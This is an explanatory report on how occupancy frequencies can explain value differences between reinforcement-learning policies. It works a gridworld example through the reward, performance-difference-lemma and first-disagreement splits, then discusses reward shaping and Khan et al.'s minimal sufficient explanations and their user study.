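# Occupancy frequencies for explaining value differences between reinforcement-learning policies

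## What do a policy's value and its occupancy frequencies measure?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the program can be in. People mostly judge a policy by a single number, its value, which is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting point. Occupancy frequencies are a more detailed measurement. A state's occupancy frequency is the expected number of times the policy visits that state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's frequency multiplied by its reward.

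This makes occupancy frequencies useful for a common practical problem, explaining why one policy scores lower than another. Suppose an engineer has trained two policies for the same task, and they score 0.872 and 0.844. The weaker policy may be slow, or it may be quick but occasionally incur a large penalty, and the engineer can't tell which from the scores alone. But if each score is a sum over states, the gap between them is too, so the engineer can look for the states where it arises.

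Two works built explanations on this idea. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) set out to tell users why a system recommends one action over the others. They tested this on a planner that advises undergraduates on courses and another that helps people with dementia wash their hands. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, Lee (2022) compares whole policies instead. Lee argues that people explain events by asking what would have happened otherwise, and that a second policy provides that alternative.

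### States, policies and value

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent (the program doing the acting) got there. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. Policies can also randomise or consult the past, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that in a finite task with discounting, at least one optimal policy does neither. Both policies in the example below choose actions without randomising or consulting the past.

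Each run of the policy produces a sequence of rewards. The return of the run is the sum of these rewards after the reward at step t, counting from zero, is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Returns differ from run to run because the moves are partly random. The value V(s) is the average return over runs that start in state s.

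Two more quantities describe what happens when an agent departs from its policy for a single step. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of a in s, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is to take a first than to follow the policy throughout. If the policy is optimal, no action in any state has a positive advantage.

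### From visits to value

Write n(s) for the occupancy frequency of state s, given a policy and a start state. Its definition is a discounted sum of probabilities:

n(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Authors use different names for these frequencies. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) defines an "occupancy measure" as the expected discounted number of visits. Grand-Clément uses "state-action frequencies", which count each state-action pair separately. Summing them over the actions in a state gives n(s).

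Nobody has to sum the infinite series term by term. Separate the term for t = 0, which is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. An agent that is in s' at any later time was in some state s one step before, and moved from s to s' with probability P(s'|s,π(s)). Each later term is therefore γ times a sum over predecessors, and collecting the terms gives a recurrence:

n(s') = [s' is the start] + γ Σₛ P(s'|s,π(s)) n(s)

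The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Grand-Clément reads the equation as a balance of flows, in which the discounted time spent in a state equals everything that flows into it. The equation defines a state's occupancy in terms of the states that come before it. The better-known recurrence for value uses the states that come after it instead: V(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) V(s'), where r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking a in s.

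Each state has one equation, so the frequencies are the solution of a linear system. Khan and colleagues report that the computation needed to solve it generally grows as the cube of the number of states. Lee's algorithm starts with every frequency at zero and applies the recurrence repeatedly. He proves that each pass multiplies the total error by at most γ. Both methods need a list of the states and their transition probabilities. Where no such list is practical, the frequencies have to be estimated from sampled runs.

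The link to value takes one line. The expected reward at time t is the sum over states of the chance of being there times the reward there, so

V(start) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s) r(s,π(s)) = Σₛ n(s) r(s,π(s))

We can swap the order of the two sums because discounting keeps the total finite. The identity is exact, and it implies that a policy's transitions affect its value only through the frequencies. Laroche and colleagues prove a general version for policies that randomise or have memory, using frequencies of state-action pairs instead of n(s).

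That generality has a drawback, which their smallest example shows. The task has one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the run. A policy with memory loops once and then stops. A memoryless policy loops with probability 0.5025 at every step. At γ = 0.99, both make 1.99 discounted visits to the state, and their discounted counts for each action also match. But every run of the policy with memory lasts two steps, while runs of the memoryless policy can last one step, two, or occasionally ten. Occupancy frequencies are averages, so an engineer cannot use them to measure the spread of outcomes.

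### Why a frequency can exceed 1

Khan and colleagues give users a more concrete reading of a discounted count by treating 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step. In the university lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) similarly interprets γ = 0.9 as a 10 per cent chance of never reaching the next state. Under this reading, the probability that a run is still going at time t is γᵗ, and n(s) is the undiscounted expected number of visits to s in a process that may stop at any step.

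An occupancy frequency is an expected number of visits, not a probability, so it exceeds 1 when the policy returns to a state or stays in it often enough. In a task that never ends on its own, the frequencies of all the states sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Some papers rescale the frequencies. *Approximate Dynamic Programming By Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds* (Petrik, 2012) multiplies them by 1 − γ, so that they sum to 1 and each is the probability that the process stops in that state. It then divides the expected reward by 1 − γ to recover the value. The two conventions are equivalent, but using frequencies from one paper in another paper's formulas can give a result that is off by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

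A smaller difference is easier to miss. The count n(s) includes time 0, so the start state gets one visit for free. Lee counts arrivals instead:

K(s') = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s')

The two are related by n(s') = [s' is the start] + γ K(s'). Arrivals suit Lee's model because his rewards attach to the state the agent enters. If R(s') is the reward on entering s', the value is Σ K(s') R(s'). To use n(s) with the same rewards, one has to credit each state with the agent's expected reward on leaving it, r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s'). Both sums give the same value, but they assign the reward to different states, which matters when explaining where reward comes from.

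### A small grid and two policies

The example, which Lee also uses, is a grid four cells wide and three high from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Cells have coordinates (column, row), and the agent starts at (0,0) in the bottom left corner. A wall occupies (1,1). Entering the goal at (3,2) gives a reward of +1, entering the lava at (3,1) gives −1, and either ends the run. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent slips in each of the two directions at right angles to it with probability 0.1. If the agent bumps into the wall or the edge, it stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.99, and each arrival in an ordinary cell carries a penalty of 0.01, though Lee's text prints 0.04.

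Both policies go up the left column and then cross the top row to the goal. They differ in the four cells to the right of the start and below the top row. The cautious policy π0 turns back towards the left column from the bottom row. Beside the lava, at (2,1), it moves into the wall, because a slip can then only carry it up or down. The shortest-path policy π1 takes the shortest path to the goal from every cell, even though it occasionally slips into the lava.

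Both policies are reasonable ones to compare, because each is optimal for some range of step costs. Gao, who draws the same grid upside down, gives the ranges without discounting as 0 to 0.0221 for the cautious policy and 0.0850 to 0.4278 for the shortest-path policy, π1. At a step cost of 0.01, π1 gives too much weight to speed, and the cautious policy is still optimal with γ = 0.99.

The figures in the table are original arithmetic, from solving the nine recurrence equations for each policy by hand.

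| Cell | Move in π0 | Move in π1 | n(s) under π0 | n(s) under π1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | up | up | 1.308 | 1.110 |
| (1,0) | left | right | 0.225 | 0.153 |
| (2,0) | left | up | 0.065 | 0.133 |
| (3,0) | down | left | 0 | 0.015 |
| (0,1) | up | up | 1.449 | 1.229 |
| (2,1) | left | up | 0.588 | 0.244 |
| (0,2) | right | right | 1.273 | 1.081 |
| (1,2) | right | right | 1.258 | 1.067 |
| (2,2) | right | right | 1.170 | 1.152 |

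Any row can be used to check the recurrence. Under π0, the agent reaches (2,2) by moving successfully from (1,2), by slipping upward against the top edge when it is already in (2,2), or by slipping upward from (2,1). The recurrence therefore gives 0.99 × (0.8 × 1.258 + 0.1 × 1.170 + 0.1 × 0.588) = 1.170, which matches the row for (2,2).

In the row for (2,1), the cell next to the lava, the cautious policy π0 surprisingly has more than twice the occupancy of the shortest-path policy π1, because π0 gets stuck there. It tries to move into the wall and stays put on eight moves out of ten. If one counts only entries from other cells, discounted in the same way, π0 enters (2,1) about 0.12 times and π1 about 0.22 times. A frequency mixes how often a policy reaches a state with how long it stays there, so 0.588 does not mean that π0 often goes near the lava.

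In the same cell, (2,1), the cautious policy has a value of 0.808. If the agent instead moves up once and then returns to the cautious policy, the value is 0.743. The advantage of moving up is the difference, −0.065. Moving up gets the agent out of the corner faster, but the one-in-ten chance of lava lowers the value more than the saved time raises it.

Rewards in this grid depend on arrivals, so the value calculation needs Lee's count, with all the ordinary cells added together.

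| Policy | Arrivals at goal | Arrivals at lava | Arrivals in ordinary cells | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.936 | 0 | 6.399 | 0.8720 |
| π1 | 0.922 | 0.026 | 5.237 | 0.8436 |

The cautious policy's 0.936 falls short of 1 only because of discounting or, in the other reading, because the process may stop before the agent arrives. The policy never touches the lava, and without discounting it always reaches the goal. Discounting also lowers the value of π1, but so does the lava, where about 2.7 per cent of its undiscounted runs end.

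The cautious policy's value is 0.936 − 0.01 × 6.399 = 0.8720, and the shortest-path policy's is 0.922 − 0.026 − 0.01 × 5.237 = 0.8436. The cautious policy's value is higher by 0.0284, which is the difference to explain. Counting visits instead of arrivals gives the same totals but assigns the rewards to different states. The goal's reward is assigned to (2,2), where each visit is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.798. Under π1, the lava's penalty is assigned to (2,1) and (3,0), where each visit is worth −0.109.

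## How can the value difference between two policies be divided among states?

The cautious policy π0 has a value 0.0284 higher than that of the shortest-path policy π1. At least three methods divide this difference exactly among the grid cells, based on where the policies collect reward, where they act differently, or where their runs first diverge. The methods attribute the difference to different cells, so an engineer needs to know what a split measures before acting on it.

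The occupancy frequency, value and advantage are written n₀(s), V₀(s) and A₀(s,a) under π0, and n₁(s), V₁(s) and A₁(s,a) under π1. The grid figures are again this report's own calculations.

### Where the policies collect reward

Since value is a sum over states, so is the value difference:

V₀(start) − V₁(start) = Σₛ [n₀(s) r(s,π0(s)) − n₁(s) r(s,π1(s))]

This is the split by reward. The same identity is standard in learning theory. For example, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) uses it to express regret, the reward that a learning program loses by not following the best policy from the beginning.

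The simplest version multiplies the difference in arrivals at each state by the reward for arriving there. In the grid, the cautious policy π0 makes 0.0142 more discounted arrivals at the goal, which adds 0.0142 to the value difference. It makes 0.0258 fewer arrivals at the lava, which adds 0.0258. It also makes 1.162 more arrivals in ordinary cells, where the reward is −0.01, and this subtracts 0.0116. The total is 0.0284.

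About 2.7 per cent of π1's undiscounted runs end in the lava, and each of these misses the goal's reward of 1. The goal's share is smaller than this loss suggests because π1 tends to arrive sooner when it does reach the goal, and with discounting this offsets about half of the loss.

If one counts visits instead, (2,1), the cell beside the lava, receives +0.0207, and (2,2), the cell before the goal, receives +0.0142. The four other cells on the route up the left column and along the top row receive −0.0080 together, because π0 spends more time in them. The remaining three cells add 0.0016. (The rounded figures sum to 0.0285.)

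The split by reward is useful to a user who wants to know what the cautious policy gains by its caution, because it shows that the policy avoids the lava but takes longer paths. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to change π1. Both policies move right in (2,2), so no decision there can account for the 0.0142. The agent also makes no decision in the lava, because the run has already ended. The split shows where the consequences of decisions occur, but the decisions themselves may have been made many steps earlier.

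### Where the policies act differently

To divide the difference by decisions, we can use a plan that follows π1 for the first k steps and π0 from then on. Its value is Hₖ. H₀ is the value of π0, and Hₖ approaches the value of π1 as k grows, because discounting shrinks the rewards after step k. The value difference is therefore the sum of all the changes from Hₖ to Hₖ₊₁.

Each of these changes is easy to work out. The two plans behave identically for the first k steps, so they have the same probability P₁(sₖ = s) of being in state s at step k. From there, one plan takes π1's action once and then follows π0, while the other follows π0 immediately. The gap between them is the advantage A₀(s,π1(s)), so

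Hₖ₊₁ − Hₖ = γᵏ Σₛ P₁(sₖ = s) A₀(s,π1(s))

Adding these up over all k turns the discounted probabilities into π1's occupancy frequencies:

V₁(start) − V₀(start) = Σₛ n₁(s) A₀(s,π1(s))

This result is the performance difference lemma. The advantage is zero in states where the policies take the same action, so only states where they act differently contribute to the value difference.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove the lemma for policies that may randomise. They use it to bound how far the policy their training algorithm finds can fall short of the best one. Their formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because they multiply both values and frequencies by 1 − γ.

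A version of the result appeared earlier in control theory. Cao and Guo (2004), in *A unified approach to Markov decision problems and performance sensitivity analysis*, extend a formula that they trace to papers Cao published in 1998 and 2000. Those papers cover ergodic chains, in which the system can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. The grid isn't ergodic, because a run never leaves the goal once it gets there, but the 2004 extension covers it.

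Cao and Guo's proof is short. They subtract one policy's value recurrence from the other's, which in the notation used here gives

V₁(s) − V₀(s) = A₀(s,π1(s)) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π1(s)) [V₁(s') − V₀(s')]

This is the ordinary value recurrence for π1, with the advantage in place of the reward. So the value difference is the value π1 would have if the rewards were the advantages, and the lemma follows because value equals frequency times reward.

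The lemma has several variants. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives one for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, where the advantages depend on the step as well as the state. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* also list versions that compare one policy in two environments or change both the policy and the environment. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) includes a regularisation term, such as one that encourages random actions, and adds the change in that term to the advantage.

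Nothing in the derivation depends on which policy is the better one. Exchanging the two gives a second exact formula:

V₀(start) − V₁(start) = Σₛ n₀(s) A₁(s,π0(s))

The table applies both formulas to the four cells where the policies differ. Its last two columns show each cell's share of the 0.0284 value difference. A positive share means that the cell contributes to π0's lead.

| Cell | A₀ of π1's move | A₁ of π0's move | Share with π1's visits and π0's advantages | Share with π0's visits and π1's advantages |
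|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | −0.0383 | +0.1306 | 0.0059 | 0.0294 |
| (2,0) | −0.0449 | −0.0285 | 0.0060 | −0.0018 |
| (3,0) | −0.0480 | +0.0053 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| (2,1) | −0.0650 | +0.0014 | 0.0158 | 0.0008 |
| Total | | | 0.0284 | 0.0284 |

With π0's advantages, more than half of the difference comes from (2,1), beside the lava. With π1's advantages, (2,1) contributes little, and (1,0), the cell to the right of the start, accounts for slightly more than the whole difference.

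### Why the two directions name different cells

Each advantage is calculated as if a particular policy made all the later decisions, and in the grid, changing that policy greatly changes the answer.

In (2,1), if π0 makes the later decisions, a single move up lowers the value by 0.0650, because it adds a risk of lava that the agent would not otherwise have faced in that cell. If π1 makes the later decisions, pushing into the wall once raises the value by only 0.0014, because the agent will probably still be in (2,1) at the next step, when π1 will move up and take the same risk.

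In (1,0) the effect is reversed. If the agent moves right once and then follows π0, it turns back at (2,0) and has mostly just wasted time, which lowers the value by 0.0383. But if the agent follows π1 afterwards, moving left once raises the value by 0.1306, because it returns the agent to (0,0), where π1 also goes up the left column, so the agent will probably avoid the route past the lava altogether.

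The negative share of (2,0) has a similar cause. Moving left there is right for an agent that will keep moving left. If the agent instead follows π1 after that move, it goes straight back from (1,0), so moving left loses 0.0285. The −0.0018 in the table therefore does not mean that the cautious policy makes a mistake in (2,0), because its move there is a mistake only if the agent follows π1 afterwards.

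The shares are exact even though each rests on a future that doesn't happen, since an agent following π1 never switches to π0 after a single move. Cao (2004), in *The Potential Structure of Sample Paths and Performance Sensitivities of Markov Systems*, explains this with individual runs. Cao says a jump occurs wherever the new system moves to a different state from the one the old system would have moved to. He measures the jump's effect by comparing two continuations under the old system, one from each of these states.

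A second jump can occur before the two continuations have met. Cao handles this by adding an auxiliary path that follows the old system from the second jump onward. This path completes the calculation for the first jump and starts the one for the second, so the imagined continuations cancel in the sum. The sum therefore depends only on the two policies, while each share also depends on the choice of continuation. Cao works with long-run average reward and notes that the results extend easily to discounted reward.

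Occupancy frequencies are never negative, so a policy whose changed actions all have positive advantages can't be worse than the policy it departs from. Cao and Guo use this fact to derive policy iteration, a classical method that improves a policy by repeatedly switching to actions with positive advantages. Nonnegative frequencies also mean that if π0 is optimal, all shares computed with its advantages have the same sign and can't cancel. The cautious policy is optimal at this step cost, and all four of its shares are positive. The shares computed with π1's advantages have mixed signs because π1 isn't optimal.

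### Two mistakes to avoid with the lemma

The visits and the advantages must come from different policies. Multiplying π0's visits by π0's advantages for π1's moves gives 0.0497, which is 75 per cent too large, mainly because π0 spends so long stuck in (2,1).

As Kakade and Langford show, the number 0.0497 is the rate at which value changes when a policy begins to mix in another policy's actions. If the agent used π1's action with 1 per cent probability at each step and π0's otherwise, it would lose about 0.0005. A complete change of policy also changes which states the agent visits, so the right weights for that comparison are the new policy's frequencies. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch.

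According to a later overview, *Stochastic learning and optimization* (Cao, 2009), one fundamental limitation of learning is that people can run or study a system under only one policy at a time. An exact split by decision needs one policy's visits and the other's values, so the engineer has to study each policy separately.

It is also a mistake to treat a policy's behaviour in states it never visits as irrelevant. Grand-Clément points out that a policy can be optimal from a given start and still act badly in states it never reaches from there. The cautious policy never reaches (3,0), the bottom right corner, where its move happens to be sensible because it goes down, away from the lava. If it moved up instead, towards the lava, its value from the start would still be 0.8720, and no run of π0 would look any different.

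The split with π0's advantages would change a lot, however. The share of (2,0) would rise from 0.0060 to 0.0252, because a move up from (2,0) can slip into (3,0), where π0 would now head for the lava. The share of (3,0) would fall from 0.0007 to −0.0185, because π1's move left would now be a large improvement there. The total would still be 0.0284. So before relying on this split, the engineer should check that the base policy has sensible values in states that only the other policy visits. The split with π1's advantages avoids this problem here because it gives (3,0) a weight of zero.

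An engineer could also average the two directions, which would give (1,0) 0.0176 and (2,1) 0.0083. Any weighted average of the two is also exact, so exactness alone isn't enough to decide which split is correct. The engineer has to choose the later policy that fits the question. π0's advantages suit someone who regards π0 as normal behaviour and wants to know how much value each departure from it loses. π1's advantages are more informative for someone who has π1 running and is considering a single change to it, though changing several cells at once can have effects that the separate advantages don't show.

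### Where the runs first part

The split by first disagreement avoids the imagined continuations by comparing the two policies as they are. Run both from the same start with the same slips. Until the agent reaches a state where the policies choose different actions, the two runs are identical and collect the same rewards. From that state on, one run is worth V₀(s) on average and the other V₁(s). This gives

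V₀(start) − V₁(start) = Σₛ w(s) [V₀(s) − V₁(s)]

The sum is over the states in which the policies differ. The weight w(s) is the discounted probability that s is the first of these states the agent reaches: w(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent first reaches one of these states at time t, and that state is s).

Only cells (1,0) and (2,1) can come first. The agent reaches (1,0) by slipping right from the start, and (2,1) by slipping down from (2,2), just before the goal. It can't get to (2,0) or (3,0) without passing through (1,0) or (2,1).

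| Cell of first disagreement | Weight w(s) | V₀(s) | V₁(s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.1099 | 0.8487 | 0.6577 | 0.0210 |
| (2,1) | 0.0929 | 0.8077 | 0.7279 | 0.0074 |

The weights also show that the choice between the policies rarely matters. Without discounting, the agent has a 1 in 9 chance of slipping into (1,0) before it gets up the left column. If it avoids that, it has a 1 in 9 chance of slipping into (2,1) before it enters the goal. It avoids both with probability 64/81, or 79 per cent, and the two policies then make the same moves from start to finish. The whole difference of 0.0284 comes from the other 21 per cent of runs.

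The split by first disagreement assigns 0.0210 to (1,0) because it includes the effects of later moves where π1 also differs from π0. Measured with π0's advantages, the move in (1,0) accounts for only 0.0059 of this, while later moves account for 0.0060 in (2,0), 0.0007 in (3,0) and 0.0084 in (2,1). The 0.0074 that the first-disagreement split assigns to (2,1) covers only the runs that first disagree there. Adding the 0.0084 gives the 0.0158 that π0's advantages assign to (2,1).

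So a large share at a first disagreement means much depends on which policy is in control from that state on, but the action in that state may not be the cause. Lee's switching impact also involves changing policy at a first visit, but for one chosen state at a time.

This split is the easiest to explain to someone watching the runs side by side, because it starts when they begin to look different. It becomes useless when the policies differ in the start state, because that state then receives the entire difference. Separately trained policies may well differ in many states for trivial reasons, such as taking different but equally good routes around an obstacle. The split can then attribute the loss from a serious mistake to a harmless difference much earlier, near the start.

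### How reward shaping changes the split by reward

Each direction of the split by decision is a split by reward in a slightly altered task. The alteration is potential-based reward shaping, which designers use to guide learning with extra rewards along the way.

The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state. Each move from s to s' then earns an additional reward of γΦ(s') − Φ(s). When one adds these rewards over a run with discounting, almost everything cancels:

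[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The potential must be zero where the run ends, as it is at the goal and in the lava in the examples below. Every policy's value then falls by the same amount, Φ(start), so the difference between any two policies stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell show in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards except positive linear rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look best. Rescaling multiplies every state's share by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same.

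Shaping can drastically change a split by reward, though. Let Φ be 0.5 at (2,2) and zero everywhere else. Every move that ends in (2,2) then earns an extra 0.495, and every move that begins there loses 0.5. A designer might do this to encourage a learning agent to approach the goal. Both policies keep their values, 0.8720 and 0.8436, because the potential at the start is zero, but the shares based on visit counts are very different.

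| Cell | Share with the original rewards | Share with Φ = 0.5 at (2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | −0.0019 | +0.0735 |
| (2,1) | +0.0207 | −0.0467 |
| (2,2) | +0.0142 | +0.0062 |
| All other cells | −0.0045 | −0.0045 |

The sums agree apart from rounding. With the original rewards, (2,1) was the largest source of the cautious policy's lead. Now it looks like that policy's greatest weakness, although neither policy's moves have changed. This is because the shortest-path policy often collects the new bonus by entering (2,2) from (2,1). The cautious policy more often enters from (1,2), in the top row, so that cell appears to be its strength.

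Now let the potential be V₀, the value function of the cautious policy. The shaped reward for taking action a in state s is, on average,

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V₀(s') − V₀(s) = Q₀(s,a) − V₀(s) = A₀(s,a)

In this task π0 has an expected reward of zero in every state, so the only remaining reward is what π1 gains or loses in the states where it departs from π0. Splitting the value difference by reward here, again counting visits, gives exactly the split by decision with π1's visits and π0's advantages. Using V₁ as the potential gives the split with π0's visits and π1's advantages. Kakade and Langford use the same step in their proof of the lemma, without the name, when they add and subtract the old policy's value at every time step and regroup the terms into advantages.

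Shaping doesn't change advantages, because the potential lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount, Φ(s). It doesn't change the split by first disagreement either, because V₀(s) and V₁(s) both fall by Φ(s) and the weights depend only on how the agent moves. Of the three splits, only the split by reward depends on which states the designer assigned the reward to.

The split by reward can still be useful, but this is a reason to choose the reward function carefully. In the original grid, the rewards represent things a user cares about, such as falling into lava, so the +0.0258 for avoiding it is easy to interpret. A designer who trained the policies with shaping should remove the extra rewards before splitting the difference by reward.

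The original reward function is sometimes unavailable. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the rewards from observed behaviour, and the lecture notes *Inverse RL* warn that different reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. Optimal behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the inferred rewards are the original ones or a shaped version of them, so splitting the value difference by reward is uncertain too.

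The table sets the splits side by side, with the arrival count for the split by reward.

| Split | Question | Shares of the 0.0284 | Does shaping change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reward | Where do the policies collect different amounts of reward? | lava 0.0258, goal 0.0142, ordinary cells −0.0116 | Yes |
| By decision, with π1's visits and π0's advantages | What does each departure by π1 cost if π0 makes the later decisions? | (2,1) 0.0158, (2,0) 0.0060, (1,0) 0.0059, (3,0) 0.0007 | No |
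| By decision, with π0's visits and π1's advantages | What does each departure by π0 gain if π1 makes the later decisions? | (1,0) 0.0294, (2,1) 0.0008, (2,0) −0.0018 | No |
| By first disagreement | Where do the runs part, and how much depends on which policy continues? | (1,0) 0.0210, (2,1) 0.0074 | No |

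## How few occupancy frequencies are enough to justify a choice?

An exact split of the value difference can assign a share to every state, so in a task with millions of states it can be too long to read. Khan and colleagues, the first in this line of work to explain decisions with occupancy frequencies, looked for the smallest number of frequencies that still justifies a choice. When a user asks why the system recommends an action in the current state, s₀, their program compares the optimal policy's value V(s₀) with the Q-value Q(s₀,a) of every other action a. This comparison is narrower than one between two whole policies because only the first action differs.

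### Turning frequencies into sentences

Khan and colleagues describe each state by a set of variables, such as how many courses a student has completed. Fixing some variables and leaving the rest open gives a group of states, which they call a scenario. A scenario's occupancy frequency is the sum of the frequencies of its states. The program reports these sums in three fixed sentence forms, or templates:

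- **Template 1:** only this action is likely to lead to the scenario about so many times, a higher (or lower) number than for any other action.
- **Template 2:** this action is likely to lead to the scenario about so many times, which is as high (or low) as for any other action.
- **Template 3:** this action is likely to lead to the scenario about so many times.

The program uses template 1 when the recommended action has the highest or lowest frequency by a significant margin, which in the implementation means twice as high as the next highest. It uses template 2 when the margin is smaller, and template 3 otherwise. Template 2's wording can mislead. If the recommended action has a frequency of 0.95 and the next highest is 0.68, the user reads that 0.95 is "as high as any other action", which sounds like a tie.

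In one case, the course-advising system recommended two courses because they lead to six completed courses by the final term about 0.86 times. The handwashing system gives prompts and explains its choices to the caregiver. In one state it recommended doing nothing, because this leads to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and to steps without a prompt about 12.71 times.

A caregiver could easily misread the 12.71 as a count of steps. The handwashing task runs for 100 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.95, the frequencies of all states add up to only about 19.9, and 12.71 is about 64 per cent of that. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to tell users about the discounting when a frequency looks odd.

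### The smallest set of terms that proves the choice

A filled-in template doesn't justify an action by itself, because an inferior action may also have the highest frequency for some rewarding scenario. Khan and colleagues therefore call an explanation sufficient only if its contents prove that the recommended action is the best. A minimal sufficient explanation does this with the fewest terms, each of which is a scenario's frequency multiplied by its reward.

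All the terms together add up to the value of the optimal policy. To see what a few of them prove, the program assumes the worst about the others and gives every omitted scenario the lowest reward, r_min. The result is a guaranteed value:

G = Σ n(c) r(c) over the included scenarios + Σ n(c) r_min over the omitted scenarios

The policy's true value can't be lower than G. If G exceeds Q(s₀,a) for every alternative a, the included terms are sufficient.

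Suppose a policy's value of 9 is the sum of two terms, 8 and 1, and the lowest reward is 0. The larger term alone guarantees a value of at least 8, which is enough to justify choosing the policy over an alternative worth 7.5, but both terms are needed if the alternative is worth 8.5. The number of terms needed also depends on the lowest reward. If the lowest reward is −1 and the smaller term comes from one visit with a reward of 1, the larger term alone guarantees only 7, so both terms are needed even against the alternative worth 7.5.

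For large tasks, Khan and colleagues split the reward into several reward variables, such as one for completing enough courses and one for covering enough subject areas.

1. For each value of each reward variable, it collects the states that yield that value.
2. It adds up the occupancy frequencies of the states in each group. The total value stays the same because all states in a group earn the same reward from that variable.
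3. It computes each group's gain, n(c)(r − r_min), which is how much the guarantee rises when the explanation includes the group's term. Each reward variable has its own r_min.
4. It sorts the terms by gain and adds them one at a time until the guarantee exceeds the Q-value of every alternative.
5. It puts each of the chosen terms into a template.

Taking the largest gains first yields the fewest terms, because a term's gain doesn't depend on which others the explanation includes. The original paper initially describes sorting by the terms themselves, which can give a different order, but its detailed algorithm uses the gains. For example, if the lowest reward is −10, a scenario that the agent visits 10 times at a reward of 0 has a term of 0, but including it raises the guarantee by 100. Khan's doctoral thesis, *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2013),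 adds pseudocode, but the inequality in its stopping test is backwards and needs to be reversed.

Khan and colleagues want explanations to change only when the model does, so they prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change the explanation. The proof for adding a constant assumes that the frequencies have the same total under every action. This isn't true of the grid if counting stops when a run ends, because some actions end the run sooner. A constant bonus per step would then favour longer routes, and could change the best policy as well as its explanation.

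### How short the explanations were

The course-advising system chooses pairs from seven elective courses. Students have three terms to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. Khan and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. They adapted the handwashing system from an existing one and assumed that the program can observe the state fully.

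The table shows how many terms the explanations needed. The last column is the second-best action's value divided by the best action's value, so a figure near 1 means the choice was close.

| System | Terms needed | Number of explanations | Mean ratio of second-best to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course advising | 1 | 134 | 0.46 |
| Course advising | 2 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Handwashing | 2 | 142 | 0.51 |
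| Handwashing | 3 | 94 | 0.62 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 119 | 0.68 |
| Handwashing | 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Handwashing | 6 | 25 | 0.69 |

Closer choices generally needed longer explanations, as one would expect, since a small gap leaves less room for worst-case assumptions.

Khan and colleagues compare these counts with a maximum of 4 terms for course advising and 19 for handwashing. Those maxima are too high, because a term whose reward is the lowest for its variable has a gain of zero, so the program never needs it. Course advising has two reward variables with two values each, which leaves only two useful terms. The 48 explanations with two terms, 26 per cent of the 182, therefore used every useful term. The handwashing results are more impressive, because that system has three reward variables and 16 useful terms, yet six or fewer were enough for each of the 382 starting states.

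The method was also fast. Course advising has 117.4 million states, and an explanation took about 1 second on a laptop with 1 GB of memory. Handwashing has only 207,360 states but took about 4 seconds, because its reward function is more complicated. Both times exclude computing the optimal policy and the second-best action. The program uses algebraic decision diagrams, which store states with identical values together, so it doesn't have to handle states one by one.

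### What students thought of them

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each. Three came with generated explanations and two with explanations from human advisors. This gave 111 responses to the generated explanations.

In 59 per cent of the responses, students said they understood the explanation without further information. In 71 per cent, they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and in 9 of these they changed their minds after reading the explanation.

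Respondents still preferred explanations that involved a human. When asked what was most convincing, 11 per cent chose the generated explanation alone, 32 per cent the advisor's alone and 57 per cent both together. About two-thirds found the advisors' explanations easier to understand.

These results support using the system alongside an advisor, but they are weaker evidence that people understand occupancy frequencies. The slides for the talk *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Poupart, Khan and Black, 2010) reproduce an explanation from the study that gives the student a chance of "about 79%" of completing six electives. This frequency is a probability because a student can finish the last term only once and the task has no discounting. Khan and colleagues didn't run a user study on handwashing, so no participant had to interpret a number like 12.71.

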